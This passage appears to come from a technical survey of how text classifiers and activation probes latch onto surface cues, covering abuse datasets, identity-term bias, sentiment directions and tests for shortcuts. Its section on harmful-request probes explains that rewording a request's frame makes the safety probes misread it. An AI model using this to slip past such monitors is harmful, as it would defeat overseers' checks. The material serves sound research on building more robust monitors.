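| Razavi (mixed) | Near random | 83.3 | 60.2–73.3 |
| Warner (mixed) | By subject | 71.8 | 49.3–61.8 |
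| Waseem (Twitter) | By subject | 80.5 | 53.0–61.7 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | By subject | 70.4 | 55.7–69.3 |

(F1 in percent, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.)

The Waseem classifier lost between 18.8 and 27.5 points on the other datasets. However, the datasets gathered by subject also contain more *implicit abuse*, which uses no abusive words, so the datasets differ in the kind of abuse as well as in subject. The near-random samples contain mostly explicit abuse, which probably helps classifiers trained on one of them work on another.

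Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random and keyword sampling within a single source. They drew random samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, and other samples of only posts containing words such as "immigration" or "feminism". F1 on the abusive posts fell from 65.6 with random sampling to 52.0 with keyword sampling in one collection, and from 33.7 to 28.9 in the other. They conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method.

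That is a useful caution about comparing datasets, but their experiment doesn't reproduce the football problem. They kept every post on the chosen subjects, whether harmless or abusive, so the subject predicted the label much less reliably. In one version every post contained "Trump", so the word couldn't help predict the label.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

Some of the words that predict abuse are the names of groups that people abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or not. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, the share of toxic comments among those with "gay" was

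p(toxic | "gay") = p("gay" | toxic) · p(toxic) / p("gay") = 0.03 · 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by putting a range of identity terms into harmless templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all ___". The resulting 77,000 test sentences are half toxic and half harmless. The terms appear in both kinds of template, so a term gives no information about the label.

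They then added 4,620 harmless passages containing the overrepresented terms to the training data, enough to bring the toxic share for each term down to the average. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be shorter. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages.

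For each classifier, they compared the false-positive rate for each term t (the share of its harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) with the overall rate:

false-positive gap = Σₜ | FPR − FPRₜ |

They calculated the false-negative gap in the same way from the toxic sentences that the classifier missed.

| | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
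| False-positive gap | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False-negative gap | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUROC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for a single classifier, so these figures are presumably totals across the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average false-positive gap per term fell from about 14.5 to 10.4 percentage points. In the control, extra encyclopaedia text alone did not help.

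The added text helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, perhaps because it is so unlike the comments. A classifier might learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose without learning that it is also harmless in conversation. AUROC on the ordinary test set barely changed, so it doesn't show the improvement or its limits.

### Comparing scores within and between groups

An error rate depends on the threshold. To avoid choosing one, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, use AUROC, which they call AUC. They divide the test data into comments that mention a group (the *subgroup*) and all the rest (the *background*), then calculate the chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one for three combinations:

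- *Subgroup AUC* takes both comments from the subgroup.
- *Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC* takes the toxic comment from the background and the harmless one from the subgroup.
- *Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC* takes the harmless comment from the background and the toxic one from the subgroup.

Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
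|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 |
| Background | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Within the subgroup, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1. The toxic background comment at 0.80 scores higher than all three harmless subgroup comments, but the toxic background comments at 0.60 and 0.50 each score higher than only the one at 0.40. BPSN AUC is therefore 5 correct pairs out of 9, or 0.56.

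The classifier can therefore separate toxic from harmless comments about the group, but it scores all of them too high. With a threshold of 0.45, it classifies every background comment correctly but flags two of the three harmless subgroup comments. Raising the threshold to 0.72 makes it classify every subgroup comment correctly but miss two of the three toxic background comments. The AUC over all twelve comments is 0.89, and it would be closer to 1 if the subgroup were a small part of the data.

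Borkan and colleagues also define an *average equality gap*, which compares scores for comments with the same label. It is 0.5 minus the chance that a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment. For the harmless comments above, the gap is 0.5, the maximum, because every subgroup comment scores higher than every background comment. The measure can detect a shift in scores even when every toxic comment still scores above every harmless one. Borkan and colleagues caution that not every such difference is a harmful bias.

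They applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. On the template sentences, the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, so it scored harmless sentences with that word as more toxic than toxic sentences with other terms more often than not. A later version, trained with the balancing method from Dixon and colleagues, raised BPSN AUC to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

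Dixon and colleagues had proposed a different measure, pinned AUC, but *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found it ineffective when the share of toxic comments differs between groups, as it usually does. In 1.8 million real comments that Borkan and colleagues released, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people. On these comments, the later version of Perspective improved mainly for short texts, which made up most of the data added for balancing.

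The collection comes from the Civil Comments platform, which also supplied the toxicity data for Aparin and Gaintseva's probes. Probing datasets often contain equal numbers of each label, which makes the identity cue look stronger. Weighting toxic and harmless comments equally raises the toxic share among comments about homosexual people from 28% to about 82%. The Perspective results don't show whether a probe would use this cue, but one could test this by calculating the same three AUCs from the probe's scores, w · h + b.

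### When the identity term should count

Requiring a probe's score to stay the same when one identity term replaces another seems right for "I am a gay man", but not for every sentence. Wiegand and colleagues quote a post whose writer claims never to have had an intelligent conversation with a woman. Replacing "a woman" with "a parrot" removes the insult. Another of their examples accuses Muslims of marrying children, whereas the same claim about medieval kings would be a remark about history.

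In such posts, the identity term and the stereotype together help determine the correct label. A probe that ignored the identity term would have to treat the insult and the remark about parrots alike. Deleting identity information from the vectors would cause the same problem, much as deleting word overlap damaged an inference model in experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

The subgroup measures don't require this kind of invariance. They test whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones, and a probe may use the identity term to achieve that. Swapping terms is still a useful test if people check that the label should stay the same after each swap. Pairs whose labels should differ are just as informative, because they show whether the probe combines the term with its context.

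All of this depends on the labels being right. Razo and Kübler describe research in which annotators judged fewer posts in African American English to be abusive after the researchers drew their attention to dialect. If the original labels are biased, a probe that reproduces the bias will look accurate on every subgroup measure.

### Template reviews and natural reviews

Templates are a simple way to keep the subject constant in sentiment datasets. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later version of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction in language models' activations that represents sentiment. They used short statements about films that differ only in an adjective and a verb of opinion, such as "I thought this movie was ___, I ___ it". Because every statement is about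 a film, a probe can't use the subject to predict the label.

The words in the template's slots can still be a confound. A direction found with the template might represent the overall sentiment of a text or only whether individual words are pleasant, because the two always agree within the template.

Tigges and colleagues also tested natural film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which a model classified without further training. When they removed the sentiment direction from the model's activations, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the direction isn't just a feature of the template and that the model uses it. An ordinary probe score can't establish that a model uses a direction.

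Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. A comma is the same token in a good review and a bad one, so the sentiment information there must have come from other words through attention. This counts against the idea that the direction only reflects a lookup table for single tokens. But the model may still collect the pleasantness of earlier words at the comma without working out what the whole sentence means, since a review full of pleasant words is usually favourable. Reviews that use pleasant words to make a complaint would show whether the direction tracks word pleasantness or sentence meaning. The natural reviews were also about films, so they don't test whether the direction works for other subjects.

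*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. It compares activations for positive and negative descriptions of the same event, so the difference between them can't come from the event. This controls for subject matter more closely than comparing two collections of reviews would.

The evidence that text classifiers rely on surface cues is mixed. Wang and Culotta's word-count classifier relied on names such as "seagal", but the automated search in *UNMASK* found no surface cues that its two fine-tuned language models used to classify sentiment.

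### Trigger words and instruction patterns in harmful requests

Researchers build datasets of harmful requests much as they build datasets of abuse, by combining harmful examples with an unrelated collection of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tested probes that scored above 98% on such data, and a word-count classifier did nearly as well. They also tested the probes on new collections and edited prompts, so their evidence is directly about activations.

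Researchers trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of examples from Dolly, another harmless set, but recognised only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two new sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

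Guessing would score above 0%, so the probes must have learned a cue that led them to the wrong answer. They may have relied on sentence form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca contains many commands. A probe that had learned to treat commands as harmless would miss a harmful request that began with "Write".

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these edited requests as harmless, so the remaining wording was usually enough to trigger them without the dangerous words. One caption in the paper describes this result as high accuracy, but the text and the follow-up experiment are consistent only with low accuracy.

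GPT-4o then reworded the edited requests to change the frame as well. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the reworded requests as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on instruction patterns.

The evidence for that is good, but the recovery is less informative than it looks. The paper doesn't report how the probes classified harmful requests that GPT-4o reworded in the same way. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the rewording just made every request resemble the harmless training data. The editing instructions also required replacements that sound like the original words, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the edited requests may have been too strange for any classifier to label sensibly.

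Probes on the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98% on data like their training data. They classified only 23% to 33% of the AdvBench requests as harmful. Logistic regression and an MLP failed on the edited prompts in the same way as the original support vector machines. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the flaw is inherent to probing. But all the classifiers were trained on the same confounded data, and the harmless examples did little to teach them to ignore the frame. Adding the edited requests to the training data as harmless examples would have tested the claim.

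The models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a request was safe, they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This suggests that the information was available and the probes missed it. The evidence would be stronger if the models had also classified the edited requests, because a model could use the same shortcuts as a probe on the four standard datasets.

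### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest is a set of prompts for finding systems that react to words instead of intent. One of its harmless prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). XSTest pairs such prompts with harmful ones that use similar words (*CourtGuard*, 2026). Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

They attribute these errors to trigger words. That is plausible, but "How to kill a Python process" is also phrased as a how-to question, and the earlier experiments showed that this phrasing alone can trigger the probes. Comparing it with "How to stop a Python process" would show how much the word "kill" adds.

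A probe on activations can pass this test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes classifiers for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The classifiers use the model's internal states from before it starts to fill in the response. With a classifier that used the prompt's states, the model refused no more often on XSTest than it did without any defence. A classifier that used states on the response side detected more attacks but raised the refusal rate.

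The same paper shows why ordinary harmless prompts, which rarely contain words like "kill", are a poor check. Two other defences refused fewer than 1% of requests on standard science, maths and coding tests, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Guardrail models, which developers train separately to screen prompts, can also do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%, and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.6 for a small classifier. The F1 is more informative, because a system that never flagged anything would have no false positives, so a probe's false-positive rate also needs to be read alongside its results on the harmful prompts.

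### Training on many collections

A probe trained on one harmful collection and one harmless one will almost inevitably learn to tell the two collections apart. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmless chat, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training.

On HarmBench, their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81, which looks far better than the 7.5% to 29% of requests that Wang and colleagues' probes recognised with a model of the same size. More varied training data may explain much of the gap, but the measures also differ. If a probe gives lower scores to all the harmful requests in a new dataset, it can miss nearly all of them at its old threshold and still rank them above harmless requests. Perspective's scores for comments about gay people had shifted similarly, but upward.

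David and Fomin also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message and reading the activation at the instruction's last token. One version was an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. Another named the classes "A" and "B" without defining them. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding no instruction.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
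|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The A/B version worked about as well as the one that named malice, so the improvement doesn't come from alarming words in the added text. This result answers only part of the objection about trigger words, although David and Fomin say that it answers the objection. The user's message still contains its own trigger words, and the added instruction may simply make them easier for the probe to detect. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

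A drop in performance on a new collection doesn't prove that a probe relied on shortcuts. David and Fomin describe an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 AUROC points on collections left out of training. The study found that some features in the activations marked which dataset a prompt came from, but that these features did not causally account for the loss.

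## Tests that show whether a probe relies on an artifact

Control tasks and lexical splits can show how much a probe gains from memorizing words. Other tests are needed to detect reliance on cues like length, layout, topic and single telltale words. Some compare the probe with a baseline, while others use examples where the cue and the label disagree, or edit the text to remove the cue.

### Text-only baselines

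If a classifier trained on word counts does as well as the probe on the same examples, the probe's score is no evidence that the vectors contain anything beyond the words. Equal scores don't show that the probe uses the words, though, because two classifiers that each get 800 of 1,000 examples right may share as few as 600 correct answers. It therefore helps to compare their answers on each example.

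A probe that beats a word-count baseline may still be using length or word order, which word counts capture poorly or not at all. *UNMASK*, the automated search for surface cues, covered a collection of preferred and rejected answers to prompts. In one part, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length and formatting, not particular words. A probe could easily beat the baseline there by detecting long answers or bulleted lists.

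The most informative baselines, such as a classifier that is given only the number of tokens, are too simple to learn the target property. A stronger baseline, such as a small language model trained on the raw text, could pick up order, length and layout, but it could also learn the target property. A probe that only matches this stronger baseline may therefore still be working well.

### Untrained encoders

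Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't show what the probe uses either. Random layers pass on word identity, and training may make both an artifact and the target property easier for the probe to read.

An "untrained" model can still contain trained parts. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov randomized ELMo's upper layers but kept its trained word vectors. A part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% with random layers above them and 97.8% with trained ones, so about two thirds of the improvement over word vectors came without training the upper layers. When the task was labelling phrases by grammatical type, the scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so most of the improvement depended on training those layers.

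### Adding the vectors to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what the vectors add. Suppose that half the words in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs. For 80% of them, the word alone determines the part of speech, and the other 20% are equally likely to be either. A baseline probe given only the word gets 90% right. A probe on a representation that records part of speech for the ambiguous words and nothing else gets 60% right. The difference is -30 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

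Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both inputs:

1. Choose a baseline B, such as the word's context-free vector.
2. Train a probe on B joined end to end with the representation R.
3. Train a second probe on B joined with a vector of zeros, so that the inputs have the same size.
4. Subtract the second probe's performance from the first's.

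With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, this estimates

gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

Y is the label, and H is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in a chosen family, such as all linear probes, can reach with the inputs after the bar. In the example, H(Y | B) is 0.2 bits because, given B, the label is a coin flip for one word in five. H(Y | B, R) is zero, so the gain is 0.2 bits. Subtracting the separate results instead gives H(Y | B) − H(Y | R) = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits.

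Restricting the probes to a family makes H a measure of what a probe can use. If any decoder were allowed, a code that gave every sentence an arbitrary unique number would carry as much information about the label as BERT's vectors do.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes predicted part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second only because the first layer encodes word identity more clearly. Hewitt and colleagues later tested this using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline.

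| Labels | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of dependency | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

(Gain over the baseline, in bits.)

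The first layer's lead on part of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01, so much of that lead came from information already in the word vectors. On RoBERTa, the conditional results showed that only the part-of-speech information available from the word vectors faded in the later layers. With subtraction, part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade.

In theory, the conditional gain can't be smaller than the subtracted one, because a probe given both B and R can do at least as well as one given R alone. For sentiment in the first layer, the conditional gain is smaller by about 0.01 bits, which must be estimation error. The remaining 0.01-bit lead on fine-grained part of speech is about the same size as this error, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

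To test for artifacts, a researcher can put the known cues, such as word counts, length or template number, into the baseline B. For example, the researcher can add activations to a classifier that already has the text's length. A gain over B means that the activations help this family of probes beyond what it can get from B.

The gain can still come from an artifact if B omits a cue or contains it in a form the probe can't fully use. For example, if B contains the text length n as a single number, a linear probe can still gain from a component of 1/n in R, just as subtracting a straight line in length left some length information behind. Entering length as a set of separate ranges would prevent this.

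A gain of zero can also be misleading. If the cue in B predicts the label perfectly, R cannot improve the prediction, however well R represents the target property.

### Counting the effort of learning the labels

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov measure both by imagining that Alice has to send the labels to Bob, who already has the vectors. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs. In their *online code*, she proceeds as follows:

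1. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on those labels.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to encode the next portion. A label that the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time.

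The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next portion of labels | its vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and pᵢ is the probe after its i-th round of training. A probe that learns from few examples gets a short code. Their other method, the *variational code*, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels, so it favours simple probes.

They compared real part-of-speech tags with the random tags of a control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

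| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

(Accuracy in percent, online code in kilobits.)

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags had a much longer code because the probe had to learn them word by word. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, since the random seed changed which of the upper two layers ranked higher by accuracy but not by code length.

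The two codes sometimes give different results, though. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65 kilobits).

A short code is good evidence that the probe isn't memorizing thousands of separate words, but it isn't evidence against a simple artifact, which is very easy to learn. In the film example, the word matched the label 90% of the time, and the network's estimate of the sentiment matched it 80% of the time. For 10,000 such reviews, a probe that reads only the word needs about 4,700 bits to encode the labels, and one that reads only the sentiment needs about 7,200, not counting the bits needed to learn either probe. Judged by code length, the shortcut therefore looks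 better encoded than the sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that one can combine the two methods by measuring code length with and without R. That would at least remove the advantage provided by any cue in the baseline.

### Where the cue and the label disagree

If a researcher suspects a particular cue, the simplest test is to score the probe separately on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose a test set of 2,000 film and shop reviews gives these results:

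| Reviews | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "film" | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Negative, without "film" | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Positive, without "film" | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Negative, with "film" | 100 | 42 | 42% |

The cue and the label agree in the first two rows, where the probe gets 97% right. They conflict in the last two, where it gets 40%. The pooled score is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 40% = 91.3%

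A probe with 91.3% accuracy in every row would have the same pooled score. If the cue agreed with the label only half the time, and accuracy in each row stayed the same, the first probe's pooled score would fall to 68.5%, while the second's would stay at 91.3%.

A gap this large suggests that the probe relies on the word "film" or something that accompanies it, such as other words about cinema. Replacing only "film" in the same reviews would distinguish these two possibilities.

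Wrong labels can produce a similar gap. Suppose the cue truly agrees with the sentiment in 1,900 of 2,000 reviews, and an annotator mislabels 5% of each group. Then 95 of the 1,900 will look like conflicts and 5 of the other 100 will look like agreements, so 95 of the 190 apparent conflicts are mislabeled. A perfect sentiment probe would score 99.7% where cue and label seem to agree and 50% where they seem to conflict. Researchers should read the conflict examples before drawing conclusions from a gap.

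The test also needs enough conflict examples. A score of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 200 examples and about 21 points with 20. Researchers can write more examples, as Devbunova did by rewriting user requests in benchmark format, but a probe can then use the origin of the new texts as a cue.

Conflict examples may simply be harder, too. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by comparing the probe with a "clean" one, trained on data in which the cue never varies. Their *spuriousness score* is

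ψ = | 1 − (accuracy on conflicts) / (clean probe's accuracy on conflicts) |

If the clean probe gets 80% of the conflict examples right, the probe above has a score of |1 − 0.40/0.80| = 0.5. If the clean probe gets only 42% right, the score is about 0.05, and most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the examples.

The clean probe can be hard to train. Nine in ten reviews that contain "film" are positive, so a researcher who keeps only those reviews should also balance the labels, which leaves few examples. This method also removes only the "film" cue, so the probe may still rely on others.

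### A cue that adds no accuracy

Finding no gap doesn't prove that a probe ignores the cue. In the proof by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, a probe uses a cue because it widens the margin, even though it adds no accuracy.

Suppose each vector has two entries, the first for the target property and the second for the cue. Positive examples are (1, 1) or (4, −1), negative examples are (−1, −1) or (−4, 1), and all four are equally common. The cue agrees with the label exactly half the time, so the two are uncorrelated.

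A boundary that uses only the first entry and one that weights both entries equally both classify everything correctly, but the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the first boundary and (1 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 from the second. Training that maximises the margin therefore produces the second boundary. The probe would score 100% in all four rows of a conflict test and still misclassify a new positive example at (1, −2). So balancing a dataset doesn't guarantee that a probe won't rely on the artifact, and a conflict test should include cases where the target property is only weakly present.

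### Removing a concept with a faulty probe

Reliance on a cue matters even more when researchers use a probe to delete a concept from a network's vectors. A common method, *iterative null-space projection*, trains a linear probe for the concept and removes its direction w from every vector:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process. If w also contains part of another feature, the projection damages that feature.

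Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial sentences made of either ten number words, such as "fifteen", or ten ordinary words, such as "pencil" and "river". They lengthened sentences that contained number words by adding "pad" ten times, and varied how often length and number words went together. They represented each sentence as the sum of its pretrained word vectors, then tried to remove length from these sums. They had trained a separate classifier to detect number words without using length, so removing length should not have affected it.

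Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. To see why, let the first entry of a vector stand for length and the second for number words, and suppose the length probe weights both equally. Projecting out the probe's direction moves a long sentence with number words from (3, 1) to (1, −1), and a short one from (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). A classifier that uses only the second entry gives both sentences the same answer before the projection and opposite answers after it, so its answers now depend on length.

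Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. When length and number words agreed in 80% of sentences, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the padding shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

The results on real text were similar. On MultiNLI, the concept to remove was the presence of negation words, which the contradiction classifier did not use. Removing it still reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. Balancing that data therefore helps in practice, though it offers no guarantee.

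These results also affect a popular test of whether a network uses a concept, which is to delete the concept and see whether performance drops. Here, performance dropped even though the classifiers didn't use the concept. A drop therefore shows that something in the deleted directions mattered, but not that it was the named concept. Kumar and colleagues suggest first trying any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

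### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built misaligned probes for a single image network, ResNet50. They trained these probes on pictures that ordinary probes had wrongly accepted, and the misaligned probes still scored well at detecting the real objects.

This shows that a probe can score well even when none of its positive training examples are correct. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary probes relied on the objects' surroundings. The second probe's positive examples are the pictures that scored high on the first probe, so it will tend to recover the first probe's direction, whatever that direction represents. If the first probe had matched the network's own horse feature, and that feature also responded to cows, the second probe, trained on cows, would match the same feature and therefore recognise horses.

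The images they examined are better evidence. The images that most strongly matched the car probe showed roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars. The building probe often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky appears there in outdoor photographs.

A researcher could run the same test on text by collecting harmless requests that a probe had flagged as harmful and training a second probe on them. Reading those requests would be at least as useful as the second probe's score, because it could show what they have in common.

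### Looking for cues that nobody has listed

A conflict test needs somebody to name the cue first. *UNMASK* automates this step for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The pipeline repairs faulty code, merges near-duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
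3. It looks at texts that contain a pattern but don't have the associated label. A pattern passes if the classifier gives these texts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. This is a kind of conflict test.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
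5. The pipeline compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

On MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to the ten cues mentioned earlier. The last step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

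The cue with the strongest statistical association, a word like "always" in the premise combined with one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models. The developers take this as a sign that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue. That is true in general, but this result is doubtful evidence for it because the average shift was still 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation. Only 1% of contradictions contain the cue, so it may have failed because there were too few examples to confirm the effect.

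On Civil Comments, all ten selected patterns affected both models' toxicity scores, and six of them contained identity terms, whereas the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. But one of the ten patterns was a list of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered the probability of toxicity by more than 65 points. Because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, the models were right to change their answers if the edits made the comments harmless.

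The sentiment results are also hard to interpret. None of the 13 word patterns tested on two collections of film reviews had a significant effect on BERT. The developers expected this, because words like "terrible" express the property itself. But the edits had to keep each complaint negative, and changing one word would barely affect a classifier that adds up many negative words. The result shows that these patterns weren't decisive, but it doesn't show that the classifier understood the reviews.

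An edit also can't keep everything else in a text fixed. The pipeline often removes several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each, and it can't find cues that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as topic or style.

These experiments tested trained models rather than probes, but the same edits would work for a probe. If an edit changes a text's vector from h to h′, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w · (h′ − h). A large change is good evidence of a shortcut if the correct label stayed the same and nothing else relevant changed.

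### The network may still represent the property

As in the film example, a probe can fail a conflict test although the same vectors contain another direction that follows the target property.

Kumar and colleagues probed vectors that contained a concept and vectors that did not. When the vectors contained the concept, a probe trained on data without any correlation between the concept and another feature reached about 94.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose further as they increased the correlation, but so did the probe's spuriousness score, which showed that the probe relied more on the other feature even though the concept was still present. When the vectors did not contain the concept, accuracy was about 50% without a correlation and rose as the correlation increased. A probe can therefore rely on a correlated feature in either case, and training on uncorrelated data distinguished the two.

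Retraining can recover information that a shortcut hid. In one *UNMASK* experiment, a BERT model trained on Civil Comments had 59.0% accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity. The researchers then froze the network and retrained only its final linear layer, on data in which each cue was equally common with both labels. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 71.8%, although the vectors had not changed.

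The same procedure lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. The developers suggest that a new final layer can't correct for grammatical patterns spread across three labels, so the failure doesn't show that the information was missing.

After a probe fails a conflict test, the next step is to train a new one on data where the cue is balanced or constant, and test it on the conflict examples. If the new probe succeeds, the vectors contain information that predicts the label without that cue. If it fails, the property may be absent from the vectors, or detecting it may require a non-linear probe, a different readout position or more training examples.
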